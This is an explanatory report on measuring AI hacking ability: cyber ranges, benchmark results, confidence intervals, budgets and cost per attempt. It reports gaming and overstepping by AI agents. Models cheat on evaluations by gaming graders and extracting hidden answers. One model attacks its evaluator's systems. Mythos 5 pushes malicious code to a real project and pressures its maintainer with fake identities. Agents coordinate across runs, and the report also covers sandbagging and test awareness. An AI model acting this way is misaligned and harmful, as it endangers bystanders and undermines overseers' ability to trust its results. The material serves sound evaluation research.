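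Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, had reached step 11. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can now download a model that has completed the range.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | none reported | 11 |
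| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| Most capable US models, July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got through the entire simulated company network once, but on ExploitBench, which the two institutes also ran, it did not achieve code execution through any of the 41 browser-engine flaws. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of them on average. The browser engine is a hard target that Google maintains closely, whereas the range is vulnerable by design. A model's low score in exploit development is therefore weak evidence that a poorly maintained company network is safe from it.

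AISI announced no further range scores on its blog between August and October, although stronger models appeared in that time. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models on cyber tasks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

AISI was trying out a harder test in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in which seven models worked on an existing range and a new one. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve one final hidden string. AISI stopped the evaluation after finding that an agent in one run had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Its staff then reviewed all the runs and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI has published no scores from the exercise, and they would be hard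 to interpret because, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope.

### Steps completed and end-to-end completion

The average number of steps counts partial progress, so it can distinguish models long before any of them finishes. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 look the same if only completions count, but one typically got five steps further than the other. However, the steps are unequal. Improving from 22 to 27 steps probably takes much more work than improving from 11 to 16, though both are gains of five.

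The steps mostly have to be done in order, so when a model gets stuck on one, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the later ones with help past that point. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It may have lacked a hacking skill needed there, or it may have lost track of what it was doing over a long task. AISI points out that the record of steps isn't enough to tell which.

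A model's average number of steps can also differ from the number it completed in any actual run. Mythos Preview's three complete runs in April contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs averaged about 15 steps. The rise in a model's average therefore comes partly from finishing more often and partly from getting further in the runs it doesn't finish.

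In principle, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that stopped one step short in every run would average 31 steps but never reach the database. A model that finished half its runs and stalled at step 10 in the rest would average only 21 steps, but it would be more useful to an attacker who wants the data.

The completion rate avoids this problem, but it counts a run that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 1. An intruder halfway through the network may already have working passwords and control of several machines, and the company would have to investigate and repair the breach even if the database were untouched. Many criminals would also settle for less than the tester's objective.

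A low completion rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. A model that completes one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AISI put the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so an attacker could afford many more than ten. Repeated attempts only help an attacker who can start again unnoticed, which the range allows.

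### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Such systems are part of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment like pumps and valves. Cooling Tower has seven steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower, before they reached the industrial equipment. AISI noted that this did not show Mythos Preview to be bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model never reached any. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

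That checkpoint had completed the 32-step range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, so the seven-step range was harder for it. The number of steps depends mostly on how finely a range's designers divided the route, so completing 32 steps on one range doesn't necessarily mean a model has done more than completing seven on another.

AISI regards comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its narrow suite, because it has only two ranges, an office network and an industrial site. With so few, it is hard to tell whether a model is good at attacking networks in general or only these two.

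### AgentCyberRange

The Fudan researchers' benchmark has eight company-like ranges with a total of 156 internal machines. Each range has 15 to 23 of these, which makes it close in size to The Last Ones. Only 43 of the 156 are on an intended attack path. The other 113 are distractions, so a model that treats every machine as a promising target will waste most of its time.

The benchmark tests breaking in separately from spreading through a network. To test breaking in, Liu and colleagues assembled 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities: 18 zero-days, 56 flaws that were already public and 36 that they planted themselves. In the basic version, the model receives only the application's web address or, in the network test, the network address of an entry machine. Easier versions add a list of the vulnerable web pages or a map of the network. In the easiest version, the model also learns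 what kind of flaw to look for or which known weaknesses the machines have.

A model can't earn credit just by reporting success. For a web flaw, the grader checks that the submitted attack has the claimed effect, such as reading a random string from the database. It also checks that the flaw is on the reference list, so a model that exploits a different flaw gets no credit. In the network test, the grader looks for a marker on each captured machine. If the task calls for full control, the marker must be in a folder that only the administrator account can normally use. The network test counts captured machines, which is closer to AISI's step count than to its completion rate.

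The researchers compared six systems, each a model together with a scaffold. Every system had three attempts at each task and a two-hour limit, with at most 150 actions in the web test and 500 in the network test. These are the results for the basic versions:

| Model and scaffold | Web flaws, average attempt | Network tasks, average attempt | Network tasks solved in any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
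| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 was well ahead on the networks but only slightly ahead on the web applications. Part of its lead could come from its scaffold, Codex, which no other model used. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, and the researchers left these out of its score. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of capability, but it means the score is based on fewer runs than it might seem.

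Extra information helped less on the networks than on the web applications. With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5's score on web flaws doubled to 33.0%, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in finding them. Its network score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, so it still failed more than half of the network tasks even with a map and a description of the weaknesses. Some of those failures may be due to the time limit, since its runs lasted 85 minutes on average. But the researchers also examined individual failures and found that the agents spent too long on machines with nothing to exploit. After capturing a useful machine, an experienced human tester almost automatically searches it for the passwords and internal information needed to open the next one, but the agents often neglected to do this.

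Results also varied widely between networks. The best systems captured nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others, and the same system could do well on one attempt and badly on the next. AISI's results on The Last Ones might have been quite different if it had built a network like one of the harder Fudan ranges. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two or three of ten attempts, but this isn't directly comparable with its 31.7% in the Fudan test, which had tighter limits, more distractions and, in some ranges, active defences.

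Later results on this benchmark will need more caution, because the whole of it is public and future models may meet it in training.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular keeps its own set of multi-stage attacks. Its *CyScenarioBench* distinguishes a path, which is a single sequence of steps, from a campaign, which has several possible routes along with friction and uncertainty. The Last Ones is closer to a path. A campaign is harder to build, but it better tests whether a model can choose a route and abandon it when it goes wrong. Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents, partly to avoid contamination.

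The benchmark also records how attempts fail. A model may lose track of earlier information as the record grows, choose the wrong branch, pursue a plan that cannot work, or give up on a problem that more troubleshooting would have solved. It may also infer that it has reached a position in the network that it could not have reached. Unlike a count of steps, these records could help explain a stall like GLM-5.2's at step 11.

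GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. This difference on whole scenarios is much larger than Irregular's single-skill tests could show, because scores on those tests were already near the maximum.

Astra failed about two attempts in five on the scenarios, despite its perfect averages on single tasks in network attack and exploitation. Its weaker evasion could explain some of the failures, and individual steps in a scenario may be harder than the separate tasks. The rest probably come from difficulty with the planning and recovery that only a long attack requires. Irregular's assessment of Astra omits what access the model has at the start of each scenario and how success is determined. An outsider can therefore use Astra's 59% success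 rate to compare it with Sol, but not to judge whether Astra would have done better or worse on AISI's range.

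## When a test score does not show the skill

A test score is evidence of a skill only if the model used that skill to earn it, a requirement known as validity. Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench is evidence of hacking ability only if Astra hacked its way to each objective. In principle, a run can also succeed because the model finds the answer in a file that the tester forgot to delete. A failure is evidence that the model lacks the skill only if the task had a solution and the model made a proper attempt to find it.

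A single test can contain errors in both directions, and they may partly cancel out in the total.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the solution from training | Too high |
| The model looks up the solution during the test | Too high |
| The model satisfies the grader without doing the task | Too high |
| The task has no solution, or the grader rejects correct ones | Too low |
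| The tester gives the model poor tools or too small a budget | Too low |
| The model refuses, or fails on purpose | Too low |
| The model recognises that it is in a test | Either |

OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench because the model may have relied on recall from training. The other ways to earn an undeserved point happen during the test, and testers call them cheating.

### Cheating

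In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal through a shortcut that the task should not permit. A model can meet this definition without intending to deceive. Because models are supposed to break into systems during a hacking test, the tester must carefully define which actions are out of scope. For example, a model may read a protected file on the target machine, but it is cheating if it attacks the machine running the test.

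AISI looked for cheating by five models in its cyber tests, and all five attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates from a chart. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The difference between GPT-5.4 (about 67 runs) and Mythos Preview (about 37) is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

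AISI got these rates by using another language model as a monitor, which reviewed everything the tested model wrote and did, and labelled both single actions and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. Because the monitor can still miss some cheating, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. That also assumes that few false alarms remain.

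Asking a model whether it cheated takes less work but is not very reliable. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, was not much more reliable. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs the model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

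These are percentages of attempts, so it would be wrong to subtract 14.1 points from GPT-5.4's score. AISI says its staff review the records by hand and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated in its published results without being caught. This defence is reasonable and stronger than most testers offer, but it depends on reviewers recognising any cheating they see. AISI also expects that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

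CAISI counted successful cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a review of its old test records. Hamin and Edelman define cheating there as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and what it rewards. They sort the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to earn the point without doing what the tester intended.

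On CyBench, the model succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs, each time by finding the hidden string or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the rates were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where the model has to exploit a known flaw in a server, the rate was 4.8%, all of it grader gaming.

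The last figure is a share of all runs, so the share of successes that were false is higher. If a model succeeded in 24% of its runs and 4.8 points of that came from cheating, a fifth of its successes would be false. The cheating was also concentrated in particular tasks among the 15 in the set, where CAISI found that several models had discovered the same loopholes. If all the cheating fell on three tasks, and every task had the same number of runs, about 24% of the runs on those three would be false successes.

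In one task, the model had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a specific flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only the server's state, so it recorded a success. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time, and flooding the server didn't take much skill.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively establishes that a model has the capability. That is still true if "the capability" means what the model actually did. GPT-4o's success established that it could overload a server, which would matter to a company that earns its income through its website, but it was no evidence that the model could exploit the flaw. A model that looks up a solution online or recalls one from training shows an ability that is useful against old flaws but not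 new ones.

Unsuccessful attempts were far more common in CAISI's records. Every model shown in its CyBench results tried guessing the hidden string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. CAISI's 4.8% and AISI's 14.1% are not comparable because they count different things and most of the models in CAISI's review were much older.

The instructions were partly to blame. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the CVE-Bench prompt never told models they had to use the assigned flaw, so GPT-4o broke no instruction by not using it. The prompt also forbade some research that CAISI considered reasonable, such as downloading the target's source code to inspect it. CAISI rewrote the rules. It also decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet use in its cyber tests to installing software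 and visiting approved sites. These restrictions may make the tests understate what a model with its usual resources could do for an attacker.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Finding the cheating still leaves the tester to decide how to score it. If a model makes n attempts, succeeds honestly in s of them and cheats its way to success in c, there are three possible success rates:

- counting cheats as failures: s / n
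- counting cheats as successes: (s + c) / n
- leaving the cheats out: s / (n − c)

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes and 20 cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 60% if they count as successes, and 50% if they are left out. The 40% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly, and the 60% figure is too high unless it could have solved them all. Leaving the cheats out assumes that the model would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the rest. Models may cheat more on tasks they find hard, in which case 50% is also too high.

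METR (2026) ran into this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes such tasks half the time. The test used more than 100 tasks in software development, not hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

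| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Transformer notes that 11 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest estimate, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and those tasks most affect the estimate of a long time horizon.

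METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The independent evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR discloses this, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" in a chart would not know it.

### Faulty tasks and open conditions

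Sometimes a score does not show the skill because the tester made a mistake. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task in a way that made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The task could not measure hacking skill, because any model would have scored zero.

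The July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people during a range test, also involved faulty instructions. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system and contained the problem within about an hour. A later review found 19 distinct out-of-scope actions in the ten affected runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) were affected. Sol's two actions both occurred in one of its 35 runs.

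In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because someone was alert.

AISI gives several reasons why the agents went out of scope, including their persistence and the difficulty of the task. The faulty instructions contributed but can't fully explain it, because agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, mainly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not previously seemed necessary. AISI also had no monitoring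 designed to watch the test as it ran.

An agent that attacks an outside developer is no longer doing the task the test is meant to score. If the attack had led the agent to the hidden string, a grader that checks only for the string would have recorded a success. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Evaluators who report a success rate over repeated runs normally assume that each run starts fresh. If one run helps the next, seven successes in ten runs may reflect one discovery that later agents copied.

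AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, which used to be the default in cyber ranges. AISI has also introduced monitoring during runs and reconsidered how it designs tests, and it had promised extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These changes should make scores more trustworthy and protect bystanders. Because of them, results from before and after the summer may not be comparable, even on the same range.

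Clear rules will help, but probably not enough. In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers took the record of the worst run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the scaffold's summary of the work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A real tester would put that instruction in the task prompt, where it might carry more weight, but the gap between what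 the model said and what it did is hard to dismiss. Five of the other six models in the comparison often showed the same gap. A model's correct answer about a rule is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the rule in a long task, which gives question-and-answer exams a problem beyond those that led evaluators to stop using them for cyber skills.

Testers may also be wrong about the conditions of their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Reviewing records is the best check available, but it can miss cases. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records and found three of the four. The fourth was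 in a set of records that the search had missed, and came to light only when Anthropic was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a low score. As *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone doesn't show whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra bit of work would improve its results. Records of the runs can help explain a low score. If a model took the right approach but failed because a tool kept crashing, the fault is in the set-up, and a determined attacker would fix it. If the model never correctly interpreted what it found, better tools may not help much.

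Refusals raise the same scoring problem as cheating. A tester can count them as failures, which confuses tasks the model won't do with tasks it can't do, or leave them out, which assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the ones it attempted. That assumption is doubtful if the model refuses the most harmful tasks and those are also the hardest. Switching safeguards off avoids much of this problem, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol alongside the final one, presumably for that purpose. Turning off a developer's external filters is not always enough, because a model may also have learned in training to refuse some requests.

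A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this because its training rewarded it for appearing harmless, or because it reasoned that a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score would then be weak evidence of what the model could do once released. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models, some of which deliberately underperform, and another team tries to identify the ones that do.

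In most of the misbehaviour that evaluators have documented on cyber tests so far, models were trying to score higher rather than hold back. All five models in AISI's study broke rules to succeed, and so did Sol in METR's. This makes it less likely that they were holding back on those tasks, though a model could behave differently on another test. METR adds that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults of this kind, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

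To sandbag, a model would presumably have to recognise that it is being tested, and many now do. METR observed that Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such awareness can raise a score, because a model that believes its target is simulated may attack more freely than it would attack a real company, and so look more dangerous in practice than it is. It can also lower a score if the model suspects that its good behaviour is being tested and holds back, which makes it look safer than it is.

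Both effects complicate the follow-up to the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains why newer models behaved better. The experiments described so far can't settle this, since a model that behaves well because it is being watched would produce much the same record as one that behaves well on principle if both recognise the test.

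Awareness of being in a simulation is less of a problem for a pure capability test if the model still tries its best, because completing the attack still shows the skill. The result is less useful for predicting whether the same model would agree to attack a real company. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 had also described the real maintainer as simulated, often on invalid grounds.

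### What a published report has to disclose

A reader can't check any of this from the score alone. To judge whether a result is valid, they need the following information:

- **The model and its safeguards.** The report should identify the exact version tested and say which filters were on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) does this well. It says that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results therefore don't describe the publicly deployed versions.
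- **The conditions.** These include the starting access, tools, scaffold, budget and internet access. CAISI discovered only by reading other evaluators' records that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without.
- **The rules and the test of success.** The reader needs to know what the instructions prohibited and what the grader actually checked. This is especially important on a range like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no deliberate route. No route through such a network is "unintended", so the stated scope has to separate hacking from cheating.
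- **Every run.** A report should say how many runs the tester started, how many finished, and why it excluded any. AISI says that the two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. How impressive that is depends on how many runs there were and what happened to the incomplete ones.
- **Faulty tasks.** If a task turned out to be unsolvable or to have a loophole, the report should say whether the tester removed it and rescored all the models.
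- **The search for cheating.** This means who or what reviewed the records, how many they covered, how reliable the method was, and how many attempts and successes it found. If the scoring of cheats makes a difference, the report should give the result under each rule, as METR did.
- **Signs of refusal, sandbagging or test awareness.** The report should say how often they appeared and how the tester dealt with them.

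Ideally, evaluators would publish the records themselves. The SWE-bench project does this for the results on its public leaderboard, so when a loophole was discovered, outsiders were able to work out how much it had affected those results. Releasing complete records of successful cyber attacks would be risky, though, and would also give future models the answers. CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset, or at least the test configuration and review method.

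METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve what METR published. METR understood the review to be about confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

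## Success rates, time horizons and composite scores

After reviewers have checked the runs for cheating and faulty tasks, the tester has to summarize them in a number. The headline result for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, was that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if the tester leaves out the interrupted run and 92% if the tester counts it as a failure. The choice hardly matters here because GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model, failed every run, but most published results are much closer.

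### One attempt or several

The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate of success at least once is the share of targets on which any of several attempts succeeds, and it is always at least as high. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 30%, that gives 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten.

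If an attacker can retry unnoticed, the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts matters more than the per-attempt success rate. The per-attempt rate matters more if a failure would raise an alarm. It also matters to a criminal with many possible victims, because a 30% rate means about thirty break-ins if the criminal tries a hundred similar companies once each.

An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show how much retrying would help. Suppose two models both average 50% on ten tasks. The first always solves the same five and never solves the rest, while the second solves each task half the time. With five attempts per task, the first would still solve five, but the second would solve nearly all ten on average.

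*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports two measures. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models scored higher on both measures, with most of the gains on harder tasks.

GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate on Irregular's multi-stage attacks and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, its success rate on those nine was about 66%, because it never solved the tenth. An attacker who retried would probably get through the nine quickly, but the test gives no reason to expect the same on the tenth.

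### How much ten runs can show

A model that completes a range in three of ten attempts might succeed once or five times in another ten, so its true success rate may not be 30%. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are plausible, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The exact version of the interval works directly from the probability of each possible count, which makes it suitable for small samples. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the true rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 7%. The upper limit is the rate at which the model would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. These are the intervals for some of the counts that AISI and others have reported:

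| Model and range | Runs completed | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best US model in July, The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The uncertainty also affects estimates for repeated attempts. With five tries, a model whose true rate is 30% has an 83% chance of completing the range at least once. That chance is about 30% if the true rate is 7%, and over 99% if it is 65%.

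The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the earlier one, but with ten runs each, this is weak evidence that it is better. Any true success rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. If the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of their twenty runs succeeded in total, chance alone would put them at least three successes apart about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had got stuck, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

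Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Kimi K3 and the best US model overlap between 35% and 45%, yet if the models were equally good, a gap of six or more successes would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Testing the difference directly is better than comparing the intervals by eye. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each model.

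More runs would narrow the interval only for that range, not for a differently built network. Averages over a suite of tasks have the same problem. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models were at expert level. Five attempts at each of those eight are much less informative than one attempt at each of 40 different tasks, because a model that is good at one task will tend to succeed at it repeatedly.

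### Larger budgets

Success rates also depend on when the tester stops the run. Testers usually cap the number of tokens or turns (rounds in which the model acts and reads the result). The cap mattered little for older models, which soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from an error. A higher cap mostly made their failed runs more expensive.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from early 2026, found that this had changed with models released from November 2025. The two organisations ran older and newer models on some of their private tasks with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

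Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would add another 5.4 points and double the maximum cost. A model that scores low on a small budget can therefore exceed a safety threshold on a large one.

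*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that all ten models it examined on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the bar for improvement was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in token budget. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 early in the attack and Mythos Preview near the end. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has reached the limit of its ability or that it has little of the attack left to complete.

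A token budget can go into one long attempt or several short ones, and the choice can decide whether a model succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (summer 2026) reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt at 100 million, but all ten would have failed. Repeating attempts raises the chance of success only if each attempt is long enough to succeed.

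AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in step with the time it takes a skilled person. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these usually matter most for judging whether a model could attack a company without help.

### What an attempt costs

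Even runs with large token budgets are cheap by the standards of professional hacking. In the joint study, AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest.

In July 2026, AISI compared the prices of full 100-million-token runs on a cyber range. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The prices for the two open-weight models are their developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

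An attacker could buy 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would not help them complete The Last Ones if the model lacks a skill it needs there, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The price comparison is more useful on tasks that both models always solve. On these, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. On the tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

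Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each run costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $500 on average. When the token budget for each run is very small, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost per success until the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong, and then the cost rises again. An attacker would want to stop runs near the lowest point, but an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability has to use a larger budget.

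Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Every run succeeded, so the cost per success equalled the average cost per run, which is presumably higher than $50. A set-up error also gave the model a head start.

A personal note published by METR (2026) suggests that testers can report a score alone if the budget was reasonable and extra spending barely changes the score. If extra spending still brings large gains, the measure has to take spending into account. This is now the case for most cyber tests, so AISI recommends publishing a curve of success against budget.

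### Time horizons

A time horizon converts a model's success rates into the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. AISI calculates its cyber time horizon from its narrow suite of single-skill tasks. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It fits a curve of success against human time, and the time horizon is the point where success falls to 80%.

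METR does the same for software tasks, usually at 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its basic equation. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

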